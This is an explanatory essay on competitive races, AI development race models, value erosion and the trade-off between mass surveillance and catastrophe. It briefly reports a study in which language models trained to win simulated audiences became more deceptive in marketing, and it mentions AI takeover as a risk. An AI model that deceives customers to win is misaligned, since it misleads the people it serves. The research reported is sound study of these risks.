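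The fish farmers are in a prisoner's dilemma, but the dystopia is closer to an assurance game. Nobody in the dystopia gains by enforcing its rules once the others stop, so credible news that the others are about to stop could be enough to end it. The economist Timur Kuran explained the sudden collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 in a similar way. Many people had hidden their opposition, and each new protest showed others that it was safer to join. The match is only partial, because those governments had rulers who benefited from them.

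### What has held competition back

Alexander thought four things had kept these traps from destroying everything people value. The first was spare resources. People in rich countries produce far more than they need to survive, so they can have art, leisure and inefficient laws. Minds that could copy themselves quickly would use up the surplus.

Physical limits are the second protection. Workers need food and sleep, so an employer who denies them these gets less work out of them. Alexander also suggested that cruelty made slavery less productive, and that slaveholders in the American South remained cruel partly because officials obstructed gentler methods. This is a poor example, because most economic historians since the 1950s have found that Southern slavery was profitable for the slaveholders. Physical limits may keep workers alive without making them freer. Drugs and tracking devices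 could weaken even that protection, and robots need neither food nor sleep.

The third is that competitors often have to please people. A coffee plantation must satisfy its customers and offer wages that attract workers, and politicians must win votes. But if the plantation buys robots, it no longer needs the workers, who may then be too poor to matter as customers. Competitors can also persuade people instead of serving them well. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent rise in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing. The effect on real customers may be different.

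The last restraint is coordination, which for Alexander meant agreements and a way to enforce them. Governments provide both, but so do guilds, religions and students who shun cheaters. The internet helps people organize, while untraceable ways of trading make rules harder to enforce. Those same tools can protect people from a government that abuses its power, so someone who values liberty has reasons both to want them and to worry about them.

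In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Alexander had described a world much worse than the real one. He went through Alexander's examples one by one. Poison rarely gets into the coffee, for instance, and many families spend reasonable amounts on housing. Europe and Japan spent so little on their armed forces for so long that the United States complained.

In a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, Zvi argued that competition destroys all other values only under conditions that real markets never fully meet, such as identical products and fully informed buyers. Even farmers' markets, a standard example of near-perfect competition, fall well short. Perfect competition also doesn't necessarily make people poor. It reduces a seller's profit to what the seller could earn elsewhere, and customers benefit from the low prices. Sellers end up at subsistence only if they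 could do no better elsewhere.

Zvi added that groups which sacrifice everything for short-term advantage tend not to last. They stop maintaining their infrastructure or raising enough children, and the next shock destroys them.

Some of Zvi's examples support Alexander, though, because they involve coordination. Food safety laws help keep poison out of coffee, and American military protection allowed allies to spend less on their own defense. The two writers disagree mainly about the present. Zvi conceded that these replies would not hold against artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do almost any human work, and that a technologically advanced world that had stopped changing would be in more danger.

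### Can any ruler stand outside the competition?

Alexander took seriously the argument for monarchy that a king with no rivals left is free to do what is best for everyone. But he saw that such a king could be a tyrant like the emperor Caligula, and he described the choice between tyranny and failed coordination as a hard trade-off. He also did not think a well-run community could wall itself off, because outsiders would eventually overwhelm it with better weapons or a stronger economy. He proposed instead a superintelligent AI that shared human values and could permanently suppress every competitor.

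Several readers objected that no monarch has ever stood outside the competition. Kings and dictators need generals, officials and tax collectors, who may prefer someone else. Caligula had ruled for less than four years when officers of his guard killed him. *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, argues that all rulers must satisfy a group of supporters, and that dictators and elected leaders differ mainly in the size of that group. A ruler with 1,000 gold coins who needs ten generals can pay each of them 100. One who needs a million voters could give each only a thousandth of a coin, so would do better to spend the money on roads and courts. Concentrating power therefore tends to make a ruler compete for the favor of fewer people.

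This objection is weaker against Alexander's AI, which might need no human supporters. But people could not then restrain it by refusing to cooperate, as taxpayers sometimes restrained kings. Their liberty would depend entirely on whether its designers had given it the right values.

### Assadi's three escapes

Guive Assadi, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, defined the problem more carefully in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023). The paper calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied still counts as chosen, as does a future with markets or elections that people set up on purpose.

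Assadi's main historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land than foraging did. Farmers could therefore support larger groups and tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, partly because early farmers were less healthy than foragers, but Assadi replies that nobody made that mistake. Individual families may well have decided to plant crops, but no one could decide whether the whole world should live by farming.

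Assadi accepts that people today can often make choices that put them at a disadvantage without serious consequences. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Such choices may persist partly because technology changes too fast for the most competitive practices to spread everywhere before they are out of date. If technological progress ended, selection would have time to spread them. Competition could also change what people want, so that a later generation with the power to choose would choose differently from people today.

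Assadi sees three possible escapes. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but do lasting harm. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent, and a similar jump today could take a country from 15 percent to 95. The government would also have to last, since even a million years is only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.

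Strong multilateral coordination, in which independent powers make agreements that hold, could achieve the same thing. Countries did this when they phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, and fishing communities have done it on a small scale. Rivals often fail to agree because they cannot prove how strong they are without giving away secrets, or because they cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so it gets 60 percent of the disputed land. The land makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more.

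Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But each would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants tried to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear warheads before disarmament. The winner's program could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this, because the code of a neural network may reveal little about what it will do.

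The third way to escape competition is a strong defensive advantage, where defending is so much easier than attacking that a community can ignore its competitors. The foragers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years partly because farmers could not reach them by sea. Bostrom leaves out this possibility when he argues that competition between countries creates the need for a singleton.

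Anyone willing to guess how likely each escape is can calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 gives a minimum of about 0.25. The true figure could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. Assadi would reduce the result to allow for human extinction or an AI takeover. A 10 percent chance of either happening first would lower 0.25 to about 0.23.

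Assadi's calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three escapes are missing. Zvi's argument gives some reason to doubt this, because imperfect competition might leave people room to choose for a very long time. If the chance were only 50 percent, the minimum would fall to about 13 percent. The result also depends heavily on the guesses about each escape. Someone who thought each had an 80 percent chance of existing, even if the earlier ones did not, would get less than 1 percent.

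Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good. The danger is value erosion, the lasting loss of things people care about because keeping them is a competitive handicap. Assadi doubts that much can be done about it. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, deciding to stop it may not achieve much, and an attempt to build a world government could end in tyranny.

### Unchosen and unfree futures

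Whether people chose their future is a separate question from whether they are free. Assadi says humanity would count as choosing its future if some group of people fixed the goals of the AI systems that ran the world from then on. Leaders who never aged could also keep the future on a chosen course by staying in office indefinitely. Either arrangement would avoid an evolutionary future but could leave nearly everyone under a power they could not remove.

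People can also be free in a future that nobody chose. Hanson's frontier settlers have almost no room for luxuries, but no distant government can give them orders. By Berlin's definition they may be very free, since physics and competition limit them but no person forbids them anything. The dictatorless dystopia has no ruler either, but its citizens live under constant threat from one another, so they are unfree by both Berlin's and Pettit's definitions.

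Competition between the powerful can even free the people beneath them. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's population in 1348 and 1349, making workers scarce. Landlords wanted to keep wages down and stop peasants from leaving, and Parliament capped wages in 1351. But individual landlords often broke the rules to attract the workers they needed. They were in something like a multipolar trap, and their failure to coordinate helped free the serfs. Serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500. In much of eastern Europe, the state gave landlords more help in holding on to their peasants, and serfdom became harsher.

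Assadi's definition is ambiguous about cases like this. It describes a direction that "almost no one" would have chosen, but it also compares the outcome with what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand. The end of English serfdom was unchosen by the second test, even though the serfs would gladly have chosen it.

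## Formal models of technology races (2013 onwards)

Bostrom and Alexander argued that competitors would sacrifice things they value, but they did not work out how much a competitor would give up or what would change that amount. Since 2013, economists and political scientists have tried to work this out with mathematical models of races to build a dangerous technology. Nearly all the models are about accidents, so they apply to privacy or due process only under certain conditions.

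### The original model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, or skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- *µ* is the highest possible capability. A high *µ* means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.
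- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The teams end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

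Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

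s = µ / (e × n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 on its own would win more often but get only 0.238, and one that raised it to 0.6 would get 0.243. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, and each would have got 0.5. They have given up half their safety without either gaining on the other.

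If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each sets its safety at half its capability in equilibrium. Against a rival that does this, a team with capability *c* and safety *s* has a 2(*c* − *s*) chance of winning, so its expected payoff is *s* × 2(*c* − *s*), which is highest when *s* is *c*/2. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the chance of disaster is about 67 percent.

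If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage. A leader with an advantage of 0.3 can choose a safety level as high as 0.3 and still win. If the leader chose 0.4, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1, and at maximum enmity it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. The average advantage is one third, so the average risk is again 67 percent.

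That average combines races with very different risks. When teams know each other's capabilities, a close race becomes more dangerous and a lopsided one becomes safer. If the two capabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the chance of disaster is 65 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 90 percent when both teams know both. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the same change in information lowers the chance from 55 percent to 30 percent.

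### What makes the race more dangerous

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other values:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

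Reducing enmity or making skill more important never makes the race less safe. Ignorance of all capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge. But a race in which teams know only their own capability is not always safer than one in which they know everyone's, as the third row shows.

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent. If every team knows all the capabilities, the same change raises the risk from about 10 percent to 22 percent.

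In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that more competitors increase the danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected payoff from reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it, although they might also believe that their own company would be safer than its rivals.

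### Luck, laggards and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modeled two states, and a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where *m* is how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning if *m* is 6 and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 50. In their main example, it is safer for both states to know each other's capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is above that. Cutting corners in a close race is less tempting when a small lead guarantees little. The 2013 result that public knowledge can be more dangerous therefore holds mainly for races that small leads decide.

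Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the American government spent much more and accepted more risk. This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in 1941, so greater enmity could explain the change just as well.

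They also considered what happens if democracies care more about avoiding disasters than autocracies do. In that case, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to be less careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can each use it immediately or wait until they understand it better. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use the model to examine whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Suppose a state that is behind will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses its technology now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 40 percent chance of losing anyway. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −*e*. If *e* is 0.3, waiting gives it −0.3 and using the technology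 now gives it −0.2 − 0.12 = −0.32, so it waits. If *e* is 0.6, waiting gives it −0.6 and using the technology now gives it −0.44, so it uses the technology now.

A state that is behind is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with inferior technology. If it catches up, it can often get the same performance more safely, so the danger may fall. A state with little enmity or little chance of winning usually holds back, and the danger rises if it catches up. The 2013 model, in which a bigger known lead always makes the leader safer, does not include such gambles by the state that is behind.

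Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger. In one example with low enmity, a state that is behind can hold back if the use of its most powerful version carries an 18 percent chance of disaster. If the chance is 16 percent, the state takes the risk it would otherwise have avoided. Larger improvements in safety reduce the total danger.

Stafford and Trager (2022) showed in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader can sometimes persuade a rival to stay out of a dangerous line of research by sharing other discoveries. When the prize is large, whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

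Two more recent models let firms respond to each other's conduct. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop for good, and stopping removes any further danger. If each sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Finding out faster doesn't always help, because when firms only partly trust each other, it can make each more willing to wait for the other to stop first.

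In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can slow AI development and speed it up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can restrain each other without any government, and at levels in between they may do either. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

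These results suggest that the 2013 warning about information was too broad. Knowing how capable a rival is can make a close race worse, but knowing what it is doing usually makes restraint easier. A treaty inspector might therefore do more good by checking whether a company has stopped training a model than by publishing how capable the model is.

### Applying the models to privacy and due process

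In a race that threatens liberty, *s* could stand for how much of a legal protection a competitor keeps. The models then apply if the protection slows the competitor down, other people bear most of the harm from losing it, and the winner gets most of the prize.

Protections do not always slow a competitor down. Many parents pay more for a safer car seat, so a manufacturer that cut corners could lose sales. A company whose customers care about privacy may also lose sales if it weakens its protections.

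In these models, a disaster hurts the team that caused it, which gives the team some reason to be careful. But a government that reads its citizens' messages may lose very little itself. Suppose that, in the first two-team example, the winner always gets the prize but suffers a loss of *h* × (1 − *s*) from the protection it dropped. If *h* is 1, a total loss of privacy is as bad for the government as losing the whole prize, and it keeps half the protection, as before. It keeps a quarter if *h* is 0.8, and none if *h* is two thirds or less.

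A race can be harmful even when the racers bear the loss themselves. Stafford and colleagues found similar results when a disaster mainly hurts the state that causes it, because that state still wants to avoid losing to its rival. But rivals have much less reason to restrain each other when other people suffer the loss. In the model of firms that can slow down and speed up, restraint works because both firms fear a disaster that would end their profits, whereas companies that lose nothing when their users lose privacy have no such fear.

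If the runner-up gets nearly as much as the winner, competitors also have little reason to give up anything valuable for a small lead. This seriously limits how well the models apply to ordinary business, where several companies can profit from similar products.

A rule requiring consent before a company trains AI on people's private messages could meet all three conditions. Asking millions of people takes time, and many would refuse, so a company that ignored the rule would have more data sooner. Its users would suffer most of the loss. The race would put this rule under strong pressure if the first company to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and under much weaker pressure if several companies could share the market.

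A right to a hearing before the government stops someone's welfare payments fails the test. Hearings cost money, and the people who lose this right are mostly poor, but a welfare office is not racing anyone. From 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, and often left them to prove that they owed nothing. The government wanted to save money, and the people affected needed a court or a parliament to stop it.

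### Value erosion

The value erosion that Assadi described is the long-run version of these races. In 2020, Allan Dafoe argued that competition can erode other values just as it can erode safety, and gave privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies as possible present-day examples. *Value erosion*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his warning that the winning countries, companies or autonomous AI systems could lock in bad values.

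A single race need not cause value erosion. A company might read private messages to win, regret it, and restore its users' privacy afterwards. Erosion becomes more likely if another race always follows, so that the company never seems able to restore privacy without falling behind. Selection could also leave few companies that want to restore it.

This is an argument about what could happen, and Dafoe's examples do not show that competition is the main cause. People have also given up privacy because they like free online services. Privacy protections can also spread, much as California's exhaust limits did. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, some foreign companies gave users elsewhere similar rights because running one system was easier than running two.

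### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a recent expert survey that covered racing. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They considered 24 risks over five years but rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

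One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which meant companies or states racing for advantage and releasing unsafe AI. It tied with two other risks for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, and about a 7 percent chance if they took practical, cost-effective ones. But racing was not among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern.

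The percentages are rough. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and 79 percent of them came from Europe or North America. In long-range forecasting studies, such specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, a fairly low financial threshold, since Hurricane Katrina caused more in 2005. Damage to democracy or civil rights could also count, but the ratings do not show how much of the expected harm was political or civil.

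The experts rated concentration of power as a separate risk, giving it an 18 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new measures and 11 percent with them. By these estimates, practical measures would reduce the risk from concentrated power less than the risk from racing, but the comparison is uncertain because different groups of experts rated the two risks. If the estimates are right, a remedy for racing that works by concentrating power could replace one danger with another that is harder to reduce.

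## Mass surveillance and world government as remedies (2008 to 2022)

A world government could end a race between states, and a government that watched everyone might catch a lone attacker in time. Either could also become a tyranny that nobody could remove. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that uniting the world against catastrophes might be more dangerous than the catastrophes themselves. In 2019, Nick Bostrom argued that some inventions might leave people no way to protect themselves without such governments.

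### How totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) is about totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of life to remake human behavior. By the estimates he cites, such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, about 65 million of them in Mao's China. The main regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or a matter of luck.

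Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Caplan saw no serious opposition at home, though army officers nearly killed Hitler in July 1944. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their systems softened under successors who no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth for them. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, because Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

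Caplan thought the successors lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind. Eventually its neighbors could remove it at little risk. North Korea has so far survived, protected by China and nuclear weapons, and its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice despite the rich democracy across the border.

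A totalitarian world state would have no freer neighbors to envy or fear, so it could stagnate safely. The same might be true of several totalitarian states, like the three warring empires in George Orwell's *1984*. If Caplan is right, a multipolar world protects freedom only while some of its powers are free.

Caplan did not expect better surveillance to make these regimes last longer. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid. The threat came from officials who privately stopped believing in the system, which cameras could not detect. He worried more about brain scans that could expose doubters, drugs or genetic selection that made people docile, and medicine that kept a dictator alive indefinitely. AI blurs his distinction between surveillance and brain scans, because software might detect an official's doubts from years of private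 messages.

Caplan guessed a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He put the chance at 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and at 0.1 percent if it did not fall. Together these guesses imply at most a 20 percent chance of a single world state, since a quarter of 20 percent is already 5 percent.

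Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against tyranny better than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that if it later decayed, no free country would remain outside it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

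Suppose anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists could not have known that before doing the research. Governments could not have kept the easier method secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

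- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

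Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a few malicious people | Homemade nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| **2a** | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating technology | A nuclear first strike that the other side cannot answer | Global governance |
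| **2b** | Many people gain from small harms that add up to devastation | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| **0** | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended or expected | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution and research before using it |

Types 2a and 2b are coordination failures. The AI race that Bostrom modeled with Armstrong and Shulman is an example of Type 2a. Watching citizens more closely would not solve that problem, and might make it worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively. Type 0 is not a coordination failure, because the people involved would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly.

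A Type 1 threat could require global governance as well as policing. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country without surveillance would endanger all the others. Bostrom compares a country that refused surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. This reverses the earlier warrant game, since the enforcer would now punish states for keeping their warrant rules.

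### The surveillance thought experiment

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The Orwellian name is intentional. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors also watch the officers for signs of abuse.

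Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. This was closer to 1.2 percent of world output at market exchange rates, and was below 1 percent only after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He lists several dangers, including despotism and pressure to conform, and does not recommend building the Panopticon or judge whether its benefits would outweigh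 its dangers.

His argument supports only the power to stop acts that a very large majority condemns and to settle international disputes that could end in devastation. It does not require that power to be legitimate. In theory, a single superpower that could impose order in an emergency would be enough.

Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, because a blogger might publish instructions for a terrible weapon and leave only days or hours to respond. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a tyranny that someone would only have to switch on. By Pettit's test, people would lose liberty as soon as officials could switch the system on at will.

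Bostrom also suggests smaller steps. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. These measures would cover only some of the threats, but they would affect far fewer people.

### How many people want mass destruction?

Very few people want to kill millions of strangers, and most of those who do lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and caused no known deaths. However, the hypothesis concerns a future in which such an attack no longer takes much skill. If one person in a million were willing to carry one out, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

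Reducing the number of potential attackers would lower the risk by a smaller proportion. Suppose the number needed to devastate civilization lies somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If there are 1,000 attackers, the chance that they are enough is 75 percent. Cutting their number to 500 lowers the chance only to about 67 percent. These numbers are invented, but Bostrom uses the same reasoning to suggest that halving the "apocalyptic residual", his term for such attackers, might reduce the risk by 5 or 10 percent.

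Surveillance could also create more people who want destruction. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 book with Bostrom, makes this argument in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Ye Wenjie is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in a democracy. Still, if a government's repression creates more attackers, it could miscalculate badly by assuming their number is fixed.

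Ćirković would put more effort into mapping possible technologies, so that researchers could identify the dangerous ones and avoid developing them. This may be easier for improvements to known weapons than for unexpected discoveries. The map would also be dangerous if an attacker could use it to find those technologies.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that faster, broader research could be safer because it would also produce antidotes, such as vaccines. Suppose ten inventions remain, including one weapon and its antidote. If inventors discover them one at a time in random order, the antidote has a 50 percent chance of coming before the weapon. If they discover five at a time, the chance that the antidote comes before or with the weapon rises to about 72 percent. This works only if an antidote exists and people can manufacture and distribute it quickly.

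Even a very accurate surveillance system would flag many innocent people. If it caught all 8,000 would-be attackers but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. This hypothetical system would flag ten times that many, although officers could release many suspects after a second look.

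### Other uses of surveillance

Governments would have strong reasons to use the system for other purposes. Tabarrok points out that a world state can prevent dangerous research for centuries only if it stays in power that long. It would therefore have reason to suppress dissent, and harmless inventions that might enrich its rivals. Officials with narrower aims would want the same powers.

Bostrom's own figures show how easily the surveillance system's purpose could expand. He says the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument for building it applies only to acts of mass destruction, so those savings depend on using it for much more than preventing such acts. Once the police use it against burglary, a government that treats peaceful protest as a crime can use it against protesters.

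The harm may also rise sharply when surveillance becomes complete. Suppose a city has 100 places where a banned political group could meet. If the police watch 99 of them, the group may still be able to use the last one. Watching the hundredth could do more damage to political freedom than watching any of the others. Experience with partial surveillance may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of total surveillance.

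Dissidents need only one unwatched room to meet, but someone making a weapon also needs only one. Complete surveillance would therefore be much safer than partial surveillance, which might take away a great deal of privacy without stopping a determined attacker. Dissidents could keep their room only if inspectors could detect a weapon without learning about the meeting.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

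A surveillance state could itself cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Tabarrok notes that states have caused the deadliest events on record, and that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people. None of his examples quite reaches Bostrom's 15 percent threshold, but no earlier state ruled the whole world.

This table compares the two risks using invented numbers. The probabilities are for one century, and the losses are on a scale where the devastation of civilization is 100.

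| | Without global surveillance | With global surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of devastation** | 10% | 2% |
| **Chance of a lasting world tyranny** | 1% | 6% |
| **Expected loss if tyranny is equally bad** | 11 | 8 |
| **Expected loss if tyranny is twice as bad** | 12 | 14 |

The third row multiplies each chance by 100 and adds the results, so the loss without surveillance is 10 + 1 = 11. Surveillance is better if the two outcomes are equally bad, and worse if tyranny is more than 1.6 times as bad as the other outcome. Living under constant observation is also a harm, even if no tyranny follows. If that harm is more than 3 points, surveillance is worse in both cases.

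The result also changes if the hypothesis is less likely. If the chances of devastation were half as large, at 5 percent and 1 percent, the expected loss would be 6 without surveillance and 7 with it, even if tyranny were no worse than devastation.

Bostrom replies, reasonably, that refusing to build the system now might not keep the chance of tyranny low. After a first attack, frightened governments might rush to build a cruder system with fewer safeguards. If that raised the chance of tyranny without an early system from 1 to 5 percent, the expected loss without surveillance in the last row would rise from 12 to 20, and surveillance would again be the better choice.

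Surveillance might reduce the chance of devastation less than the table assumes. Tabarrok expects a world state to seek out dangerous weapons to stay in control. Caplan adds that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an article from the American think tank AEI, argues that free societies adapt better to surprises, so they should rely on early warning and backup systems instead. It credits private companies with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, although American government scientists helped design one of the two main ones. Adapting also takes time, so it works better against a disease that spreads over months than against a bomb that destroys a city in seconds.

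### Structured transparency

Structured transparency means designing an inspection system to reveal only the fact being checked. In Bostrom's version, several independent parties must also give permission before the system will operate.

In 2010, for example, the FBI was looking for two men who had robbed a series of banks in the rural American West. It obtained records from phone masts near several of the robberies and looked for a phone that had been close to more than one. The search worked, but it gave the FBI about 150,000 phone numbers, nearly all belonging to people who had nothing to do with the crimes.

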